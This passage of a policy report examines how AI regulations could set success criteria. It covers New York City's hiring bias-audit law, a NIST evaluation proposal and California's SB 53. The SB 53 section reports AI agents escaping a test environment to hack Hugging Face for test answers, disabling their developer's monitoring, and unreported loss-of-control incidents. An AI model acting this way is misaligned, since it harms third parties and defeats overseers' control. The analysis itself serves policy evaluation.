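The ratio could also fall below 0.8 in less extreme cases. With the men's rate still at 50%, 13 rejected women among the 20 would be enough. When Gerchick and colleagues applied their method to the real audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Employers already know how many of the unknown applicants their tools selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing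 that number, which could narrow the range.

Pooled data can hide a problem at a single employer. The rule lets several employers share an audit if each contributes its own records, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on other companies' data alone. For example, a large company's tool might advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while a small company using the same tool with a stricter cut-off advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. Both companies could post the pooled ratio of 0.95, even though the small company's own ratio is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. They also found apparently identical results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer. DCI Consulting Group, the firm Timko and Schmidt write for, conducted all the audits with these duplicate results.

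Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department does not define that phrase or set any standard for the test data. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In a large enough sample, random scores will bring every group's ratio close to 1, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

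If a tool gives scores, an audit can mislead even when it uses complete, real data from one employer. Suppose that 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6% ÷ 14%, or 0.43. The required audit would report only the 0.92. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

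The city also lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In another of the city's worked examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But in the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues studied, employers used this exemption to omit 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups. The rule still requires the summary to give an omitted group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

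The law set no pass mark for tools, but some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". An auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of that auditor failing a tool. They recommend that auditors reach a verdict under published guidelines, which would in effect set a pass mark.

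### Did discrimination fall?

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring. Wright and colleagues found that 9 of 386 published ratios, or about 2%, were below 0.8. In a later and larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are closer than they seem, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, and one audit can contain more than twenty ratios. If 2% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, roughly two in five audits with 23 ratios would have at least one low ratio.

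Both collections probably make the tools look fairer than they are, because employers can withhold bad results. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below the four-fifths line. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

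The law gives employers a reason to hide unfavorable audit results. A posted ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant or a regulator build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking Local Law 144 at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argue that a federal lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a bad audit may therefore save money by illegally withholding it.

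Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Some employers and auditors replaced the first year's audit with the second at the same web address, so the earlier results survive only where somebody saved a copy. Gerchick and colleagues compared 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024, but some of the second reports seemed to reuse the first year's data, and few identified the version of the tool. If average ratios had improved, it might have been because employers with poor results stopped publishing. Estimating the law's effect would have required hiring records from before July 2023 and a comparison group, such as similar employers elsewhere.

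Better ratios might not mean fairer hiring. The ratio describes one tool at one stage, and managers can still discriminate afterward. The audits cover race and sex but not disability, age or pregnancy. They also don't compare the tool with the people who would otherwise read the applications. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for New York City jobs because of the law. That removes the risk of a biased algorithm, but applicants are better off only if whatever replaces the tools is less biased.

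### The case for a first step

Defenders of the law can reply that it was never likely to change hiring within two years, and that critics should judge it as a first step towards transparency. Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues make much of this case themselves. They cite policy experts who argue that disclosure rules matter chiefly because they build the capacity to comply and give the public something to contest. In their view, the law already does this by creating a market for auditors and making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weaknesses of 116 audits only because employers and vendors had published the audits.

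That is a reasonable defence of passing the law, but the city could still have set a success criterion for transparency, such as a target for the share of applicants who find and understand an audit before they apply. So far, the law has informed researchers much better than job seekers. Wright and colleagues' students often failed to find an audit or notice within half an hour, even after training, and none of the 13 distinct reports explained its figures well enough to guide an applicant's decision.

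Later state laws have departed from New York City's in different ways. Connecticut's, which takes effect in October 2027, is partly derived from it, according to Cunningham and Witt. It requires employers to notify applicants but doesn't require a bias audit, although courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Illinois regulates the outcome directly. Since January 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI in employment decisions has the effect of discriminating against a protected group.

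## NIST's approach to evaluating AI standards, applied to the hiring law

Lane's report for NIST outlines a way to plan in advance the kind of evaluation New York City never set up for its bias audit law. The report covers AI standards, which are documents that set out shared definitions, rules or test methods and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Companies usually follow them voluntarily. Lane mentions hiring tools only once, as a field in which errors are hard to measure, so applying the approach to a hiring law extends Lane's proposal.

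### Status of the proposal

The report is a contractor's proposal and does not set NIST policy. An earlier version, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, dated November 2024, was approved for release as a public draft in NIST's own AI series. The final version came out in January 2026 in the agency's series for grant and contractor reports, with a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect NIST's views. Lane calls it a starting point for discussion and acknowledges that nobody has applied the approach to AI standards or any other standards. The methods are well established elsewhere, notably at the World Bank and at J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programs.

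Lane says so few people have evaluated standards because the data are poor and standards bodies often treat publication as the goal. NIST's newer evaluation work addresses a different problem: its August draft describes how organisations can test AI systems, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Passing such a test wouldn't show that a standard had improved the system.

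### The results chain and three questions

Lane sets out a theory of change as a five-step results chain. The table shows the chain for a standard beside an equivalent one for a hiring audit law.

| Step | AI standard | Hiring audit law |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, existing research, views of affected groups | Auditors, employers' hiring records, city officials |
| Activities | A committee drafts and revises the text | Auditors test tools and officials inspect employers |
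| Outputs | A published standard | Posted audits and notices to candidates |
| Outcomes | Companies adopt the standard | Employers repair or drop biased tools |
| Goals | Faster innovation, lower costs, trustworthy AI | Less discrimination in hiring |

A standards body controls only the inputs, activities and outputs, and it can't easily observe adoption. Lane suggests downloads, citations and surveys as signals of adoption, although a company can download a standard and change nothing.

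The evaluator then asks three questions. What outcomes did the intervention seek, which did it achieve, and how? Which parts worked, and for whom? What should change? For the hiring law, the answers might be that women received more job offers because employers fixed their tools, that the notices to candidates had no effect, and that the city should redesign them.

To find out which elements worked, an evaluator needs baseline data on every step of the chain for both the target group and the comparison group. This is one reason Lane advises collecting data early. Early collection also lets officials notice and fix practical problems, such as employers being unable to find an auditor.

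The approach doesn't produce a success criterion by itself. In one of Lane's examples, security standards let more US states link education records to earnings records. The outcome is the number of students and parents who use this information, and the goal is a workforce with higher wages or more suitable training. The example has no threshold or date. Lane also writes that consensus standards developed with their users "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, but an evaluation should test whether they do.

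### Four threats to a valid result

Lane describes four problems that can undermine an evaluation. The most basic is establishing causation. Many AI products draw on several standards at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one. Similarly, hiring in New York might become fairer because of federal lawsuits, or because vendors improved their software for reasons unrelated to the hiring law.

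Construct validity is a problem when an overall figure hides what happens at each stage. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that women made up 51.5% of the people registered with Barcelona's public employment agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. But a stage-by-stage audit found five disparities. The impact ratio by gender was 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, and salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. The paper argues that a New York audit would have cleared the agency, which is probably too strong a claim, because New York's auditors measure a tool's own selections and could have caught a gap in shortlisting. An average across all jobs could still hide one, however. A criterion also has to specify the test data as well as the formula, because auditors can construct the data in several ways that lead to very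 different results, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

Self-selection should be less of a problem under a compulsory law than with a voluntary standard, but it could still affect an evaluation of the New York law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) attributes that law's limited efficacy to employers' discretion over whether it covers them, so an evaluator who compared employers with and without posted audits might be comparing cautious firms with careless ones.

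Finally, a result may not generalise. A law that works on large banks with legal departments may do little in a city of small firms.

### Checking the early steps first

Impact studies are expensive, and many find small effects or none. In *When is a Program Ready for Rigorous Impact Evaluation?*, Epstein and Klerman (2012) argue that the weak results are partly due to funders moving to such studies too quickly. They propose a "falsifiable logic model", a results chain with intermediate targets that a program can clearly miss. While the program is running, an evaluator checks whether the group receiving it meets the targets. If the program misses them, the funder doesn't pay for an impact study.

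The lending company with the ethics checklist could have used this method. Before its trial, it might have predicted that at least ten of the twenty teams using the checklist would find and repair an error within six months. If only two teams did, the checklist could hardly reduce wrongful refusals by a full percentage point, and the company could save the cost of reviewing 20,000 files. This check needs no comparison group, because a checklist that leads to few repairs can't have much effect through them. Meeting the target would prove less than missing it, since the teams might have fixed the errors without the checklist.

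*Enabling Stage-Based Learning* (2024), a guide from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, similarly recommends that evaluators look for early signs of success, such as changes in people's knowledge and behaviour, before measuring final outcomes against a control group.

When a program misses its target, the funder must still decide whether to refine or abandon it. Epstein and Klerman (2016) address this problem in *On the “When” of Social Experiments*. In *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, Liebman (2024), who has run large trials and worked as a federal budget official, opposes using evaluation to cull programs. He notes that a study may find no effect because staff delivered the program badly, the control group received similar services, or the sample was too small. Funders should therefore consider paying for improvements after a disappointing result. This is a good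 argument against automatic repeal, but it also supports early checks, which can reveal poor delivery before anyone pays for a full study.

### Targets for a hiring audit law

A city could attach a target to each link between an audit and fairer hiring. The targets below are invented.

| Link in the chain | Target | Deadline after enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|
| Employers with covered tools post audits | 80% of covered employers in a random inspection | 6 months |
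| Audits describe the real applicants | Nine in ten audits have demographic data for at least 80% of applicants | 6 months |
| Employers act on poor results | They repair or withdraw half of the tools with a ratio below 0.8 | 12 months |
| Hiring becomes fairer | Women's impact ratio for job offers rises by at least 0.05 more than in a comparison city | 24 months |

*Null Compliance* showed that outsiders can't tell which employers use a covered tool, so New York could not have checked the first target from employers' websites. A redesigned law could require every large employer to declare whether software scores its applicants and how much weight the score carries. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the declarations, including those from employers that report no such software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* similarly recommends that agencies monitor the market more closely.

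The weakest link is the employer's response to a poor result. The law does not require an employer to act on one, although failing to post an audit risks a fine. Whether the employer repairs the tool therefore depends on its conscience or its fear of bad publicity and lawsuits, and that fear can also lead it to hide the audit. The redesigned law could give an employer six months to repair the tool, stop using it, or justify it to the department. The option to justify it matters because a ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination.

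The last row of the table can serve as the law's success criterion once the city adds a baseline, someone to judge the result and a consequence for failure. Before passing the law, the city would have an outside evaluator draw a random sample of employers in both cities and collect their past hiring records. If the ratio missed the target after 24 months, the Council would have to amend or repeal the law. If employers make offers to 10% of male applicants, an increase of 0.05 in the ratio would mean five more offers for every 1,000 women who apply.

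### A worked difference in differences

Because the city can't observe what its employers would have done without the law, the evaluator could use a method called difference in differences. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that received the intervention:

estimated effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without the law)

These figures are also invented:

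| Women's impact ratio for job offers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with the law | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| Comparison city | 0.77 | 0.81 | +0.04 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | +0.02 |

The city's ratio rose by 0.06, taking it past the four-fifths line, but the comparison city's ratio rose by 0.04 without the law. If the first city would have improved by the same amount, its ratio would have reached 0.82 anyway, and the law added only 0.02, short of its target of 0.05. Had the city written its criterion as "the ratio rises by 0.05", it would have declared success.

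This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the intervention, the average outcomes in the two groups would have changed by the same amount (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*). The cities may start at different levels, but no other influence may change the ratio in one more than in the other. For example, if technology companies in the first city stopped recruiting for jobs that mostly men were getting, its ratio could rise without any effect from the audits.

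Sample size also matters. If the evaluator had records for 100,000 women and 100,000 men in each city and period, and men's offer rate were 10%, the 95% confidence interval for the law's effect would run from about −0.025 to 0.065, so the law might have done nothing or exceeded its target. With a million of each, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.006 to 0.034, which excludes both possibilities. Interviews are more common than offers, so an interview ratio would need fewer records, but it would miss any discrimination by managers after the interview.

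### How the comparison could fail

A city may pass a law because its recent figures look bad. Shahn (2022) used simulations in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* and concluded that parallel trends are typically not credible when past outcomes influence who receives a treatment. If 0.78 reflected one unlucky year in a city whose ratio was usually 0.80, a return to normal could explain the whole estimated effect. New York had no citywide ratio to react to, so the risk is greater for a city that legislates after seeing poor audits.

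Employers may also respond to the law before it is enforced. *NYC Clarifies Who and What Is Covered Under AI Bias Law* (Maurer, 2023) reports that New York's law took effect in January 2023 but that enforcement was delayed until July 5. If employers had already raised the city's ratio from 0.75 to 0.78 in preparation, a baseline from early 2023 would leave that improvement out of the law's estimated effect. Records from before the Council passed the law in November 2021 would be a safer baseline.

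The mix of employers can also change. Some employers in New York stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Suppose that ten employers of equal size have an average ratio of 0.78, with eight at 0.82 and two at 0.62. If the two at 0.62 drop their tools and disappear from the data, the average rises to 0.82 even though nobody's hiring became fairer. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) derives the bias that results from ignoring such changes. The evaluator can avoid the problem in this example by following the original sample of employers, whether or not they still use a tool.

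The law may also affect the comparison city. Vendors often sell the same software in many places, so a repair for New York could help applicants elsewhere. If such repairs explained half of the comparison city's rise of 0.04, the law's effect would be 0.04, which still misses the target. If they explained the whole rise, the effect would be 0.06 and the law would have succeeded.

A city should also state in advance whether it will measure change in points or percentages. The choice makes almost no difference when the cities start at 0.78 and 0.77. But if the comparison city had risen from 0.50 to 0.54, it would have gained the same 0.04 points, or 8%. An 8% rise from 0.78 gives 0.842, so on a percentage scale the law would seem to have had no effect.

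Researchers often test for parallel trends by checking whether the groups' outcomes moved together in earlier years. Roth and colleagues caution that these tests can easily miss a difference in trends. In a simple case, a steady difference that the test would detect only half the time would also lead researchers to find a nonexistent effect half the time.

Some researchers recommend reporting how large a violation of the parallel trends assumption would overturn the conclusion. Suppose that the changes in the two cities had never differed by more than 0.01 over earlier two-year periods. If the same limit would have held without the law, the law's true effect would lie between 0.01 and 0.03, ignoring sampling error. For the effect to reach 0.05, the trends would have to differ by 0.03, three times that limit.

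When only one city has the law, even a million records leave the estimate uncertain, because a local event can affect all of that city's employers at once. An evaluator can repeat the calculation for, say, twenty cities without a law, treating each in turn as if it had one. If five of them show an "effect" of 0.02 or more, the result for the real law is not unusual.

### Cost, comparison groups and speed

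Lane cites a federal task force that recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of a proposed national AI research resource. That was a little over 1% of the operating body's proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years. A single city's law is a much smaller program, so 1% of its enforcement budget would probably not pay for a study of this size. But employers already hold many of the necessary records, so the city could take Lane's cheaper option of using existing data, and the early checks would show whether the full study was worth paying for.

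It may be impossible to find a comparison group unaffected by a similar law. Before New York's law took effect, New Jersey, Maryland, Illinois and California were considering similar ones, according to Popular Science's *NYC will require audits of AI hiring tools for bias*. Lane concedes that there may sometimes be too few cases or too many confounding factors to evaluate an intervention, but says the approach can still help people understand how it works. That helps officials improve a law but doesn't show whether the law reduced discrimination. Lane also suggests comparing one standard with another. A city could likewise compare its law with another state's, but it would learn only which law worked better.

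A better solution is for the city to phase in the law by lottery, as Ontario could have done with its surgical checklists. Vendors that serve both groups would still make the comparison less clear, but a lottery would prevent the city from choosing the early group based on its past results. Where a lottery is impractical, Liebman would accept a less definitive study. He argues that governments should try system-wide changes even if they can evaluate them only with methods such as difference in differences.

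The technology may also change before a two-year study ends. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, and that evaluators therefore tend to focus on early outcomes. Lane expects the evaluation of AI standards to be iterative and suggests that useful results might come sooner because AI develops quickly. Neither point covers what to do when a vendor replaces a tool halfway through a study.

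The problem may be less serious for hiring than for newer uses of AI. In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's policy work on AI standards, says that organisations still mostly deploy older predictive systems, and that the standards community has barely worked out how to evaluate those. A criterion based on job offers would also still work if a vendor replaced its software, because the evaluator could still count how many women and men applied and how many of each received an offer.

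## Disclosure requirements in California's frontier AI law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

The law is milder than the one its sponsor first proposed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for their models, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). Newsom then convened a group of experts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier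 AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the committee, but the final law doesn't. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### What developers must disclose

The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It imposes the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

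| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Reviewed at least yearly | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | By the release of each new model | The public |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State officials, in confidence |
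| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | State officials, in confidence |

A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, and uses outside evaluators. The developer chooses the content but must follow it. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that violates its framework, fails to file a document or report an incident, or makes a misleading statement. The law also protects employees who report dangers or violations.

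The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

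The law's numbers and dates determine which companies it covers, what counts as an incident and when documents are due. None of them is a success criterion for the law itself. The Legislature's findings mention transparency, public trust and "collective safety", but the law sets no baseline or target for any of them. The Department of Technology's yearly review, first due by January 1, 2027, covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could therefore conclude that the law covers the right companies without assessing whether any of them had become safer.

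From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. A count of incidents would be hard to interpret without a criterion. If the office received ten reports in one year and twenty in the next, the increase could mean that developers had more accidents or that they had become more honest about them.

### From publication to lower risk

Disclosure can reduce risk only if a developer publishes or reports accurate information, someone reads it, that reader can act on it, the developer responds, and the response makes an incident less likely. The law makes the first step compulsory. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers, but it doesn't require anyone to read the other documents.

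Evidence on that step comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Part of the 2025 drop may reflect changes in the test, because that year's edition used new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The 2025 edition came out in December, weeks before SB 53 took effect, so California had a baseline for disclosure.

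The index would be a poor measure of safety, though. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index scored considerably higher, so a company can raise its score by putting more effort into reporting. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking. The index's researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

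When disclosure is voluntary, developers also tend to describe the technology more fully than its dangers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand the model's workings. Most models on the platform are far too small to fall under SB 53, but the pattern supports requiring disclosure on specific safety topics.

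A count of published frameworks would overstate the law's effect. The Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so some of them would exist without SB 53, but the law added a legal duty to follow them.

OpenAI's framework has already led to a dispute over that duty. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the company published the framework in May 2026. In it, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers for the models OpenAI released between June and September, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It did publish evaluations under an older internal framework, including a "critical" rating for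 Astra on cyberattacks, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

If the Midas Project is right, a developer failed to disclose its assessment of one of the dangers that the law names. No court has ruled on this, and only the Attorney General can bring such a case. Because developers write their own frameworks, enforcement could lead those that fear penalties to make fewer or vaguer commitments, which are easier to comply with.

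### Readers and what they can do

The Midas Project's complaint is evidence that specialists read these documents closely enough to compare a company's commitments with its conduct. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) offers some evidence on whether ordinary users change their behaviour in response to documentation. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and then, as an intervention, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Adding a card was "moderately correlated" with an increase in weekly downloads.

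That result suggests that documentation can influence which models people choose, but downloads are a poor measure of safety. A card that honestly described a serious flaw should reduce downloads, at least for the uses the flaw affects, so a rise could mean that readers found the models easier to use and learned nothing about their risks. Also, the researchers wrote these cards, whereas a company that writes its own has a reason to leave out bad news.

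Far fewer people can read the confidential filings. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may see the reports on internal use. This secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of a security failure could help an attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether officials noticed a warning or asked a sensible question about it.

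Even an alert official has limited power under SB 53, because the law doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must stop. A company could disclose a grave danger and still release the model if its own framework allowed it. New York City employers can likewise post a poor bias audit of a tool and keep using it. Customers can switch to another developer, but the people a model might harm are often not its customers.

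### The first year

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California later sued the company, alleging that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets.

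*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and public accounts of the attack describe nothing on that scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies.

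Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these incidents triggered the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident voluntarily. In August, it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, although it had once opposed SB 53. Its proposed definition covered only conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information, so it would exclude a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable its monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

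The Attorney General's investigation suggests that voluntary disclosure can leave out many incidents. The complaint, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. The claims Xinhua describes are based on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

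OpenAI responded to the attack with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. But this doesn't show that SB 53's disclosure rules work, because the attack and the publicity around it gave the company enough reason to act.

California began revising its approach within the law's first year. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. Newsom asked officials how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", Lost Coast Outpost reports. Two other laws that Newsom signed in 2026 set up a framework for independent verifiers and standards for AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced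 recommendations for state-set safety standards, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

Supporters could say that SB 53 succeeded by preparing the state for stronger rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers supports this view, since outsiders could compare the company's conduct with a written commitment. The Hugging Face attack supports it less, because the evidence about the attack came from the companies' own announcements and a state investigation. Officials may have learned more from the confidential filings, but the first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027.

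### Restaurant hygiene grades

Economists have measured the outcome of a disclosure rule that had several advantages over SB 53. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display in their windows, showing their health inspection grades as letters. Officials assigned the grades on a common scale, and customers saw them at the door and could eat elsewhere if they thought a grade was too low.

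Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that after disclosure, restaurants' inspection scores rose and their revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California. Higher scores alone would have been weak evidence of better hygiene, because inspectors may grade more generously when a restaurant's income depends on the result. The fall in admissions made the study a standard argument for disclosure.

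Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined that fall in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and concluded that it was not good evidence that the grades reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness was unusually high in the baseline period and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

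The hygiene cards are therefore evidence that a grade can change how customers and businesses behave, but not good evidence that it prevented illness. A city that passes a hiring law after an unlucky year risks the same error. A researcher who had committed in advance to repeating the analysis on neighbouring counties would have had a better chance of catching the error in the hygiene card analysis.

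A comparable study of SB 53 would be harder. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, but the same few companies serve every state, so researchers cannot compare regulated developers in California with unregulated ones elsewhere. Catastrophic incidents are also too rare for counting them to show whether the law works. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident is 5% and the law halves it to 2.5%. The chance of ten years without an incident would be about 60% without the law and 78% with it, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the law had worked.

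### Should evidence come before regulation?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a demand for evidence could become a reason never to pass a rule whose effect is hard to measure. They value evidence but warn that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, especially new ones for which there is little evidence so far. They point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, whose defenders used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In their view, AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 policies that would do so.

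In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn that policy made without good evidence may be ineffective or harmful. They argue that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster, for example by requiring more transparency from developers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench ineffective rules, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm.

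The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both support rules that produce information. They differ on what a government should do about a plausible danger while that information is missing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell have the stronger case where developers hold most of the evidence, because a government that waits for proof lets the companies it might regulate decide when to provide it. The figures in California's complaint illustrate this problem. The worry about ineffective rules is stronger where a rule is costly and hard to reverse, which a duty to publish documents mostly isn't.

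Stating a success criterion does not require a government to settle this dispute. Evidence that a rule works is one thing to demand before passing it and another to demand two years later. California could have passed SB 53 on the same day, with the same duties, and added a paragraph like this invented one:

| Part | What the law could have stated |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The state learns promptly when developers lose control of their models |
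| Measure | Share of loss-of-control incidents in a random sample of developers' internal records that they had reported within 15 days |
| Baseline | The share in the first six months of the law |
| Threshold | At least 90% for each large developer |
| Date | January 1, 2028 |
| Judge | An outside evaluator with access to the records |
| Consequence of failure | The Legislature votes on mandatory independent audits |

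This criterion covers only the early part of the chain, but it is measurable. With 100 sampled incidents and a true reporting rate of 90%, the standard error would be three percentage points, so the evaluator could easily distinguish a developer that reports nearly all incidents from one that reports a third of them. Drafting the criterion would also have forced legislators to define a loss-of-control incident without requiring a death or $1 billion of damage. They might then have noticed before July 2026 that the reporting duty was too narrow.

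A developer could still meet the target by recording fewer of the incidents that occur. The evaluator would therefore need to examine some raw logs of the agents' activity as well as the company's list of incidents, which would raise the cost and require strict confidentiality.

Politics is a more serious difficulty. A bill's opponents could bargain over the criterion, and they might insist on an impossible target or on repeal if the law misses the target. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's warning would apply to a repeal clause, because weak early data could then end a useful law. The consequence in the table avoids this by keeping the disclosure duties in force after a failure and requiring the Legislature to consider stronger ones. If bargaining threatened to delay the bill, legislators could pass the duties first and give a state agency six months to set the target, while developers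 were already filing their reports.

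## Red-team requirements with and without a pass mark

Success criteria are easier to set in advance for red-teaming than for disclosure, because officials can write down before a test which result would count as a failure. Governments that have asked AI developers to attack their own models have mostly specified the test but not the result required to pass. Anthropic has defined failure in advance for some tests of its own safeguards.

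### Duties to test and report

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, archived in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the federal government, along with what they had done in response. It also directed NIST to write guidelines for such tests. Like SB 53, it did not specify a test result that would block a release.

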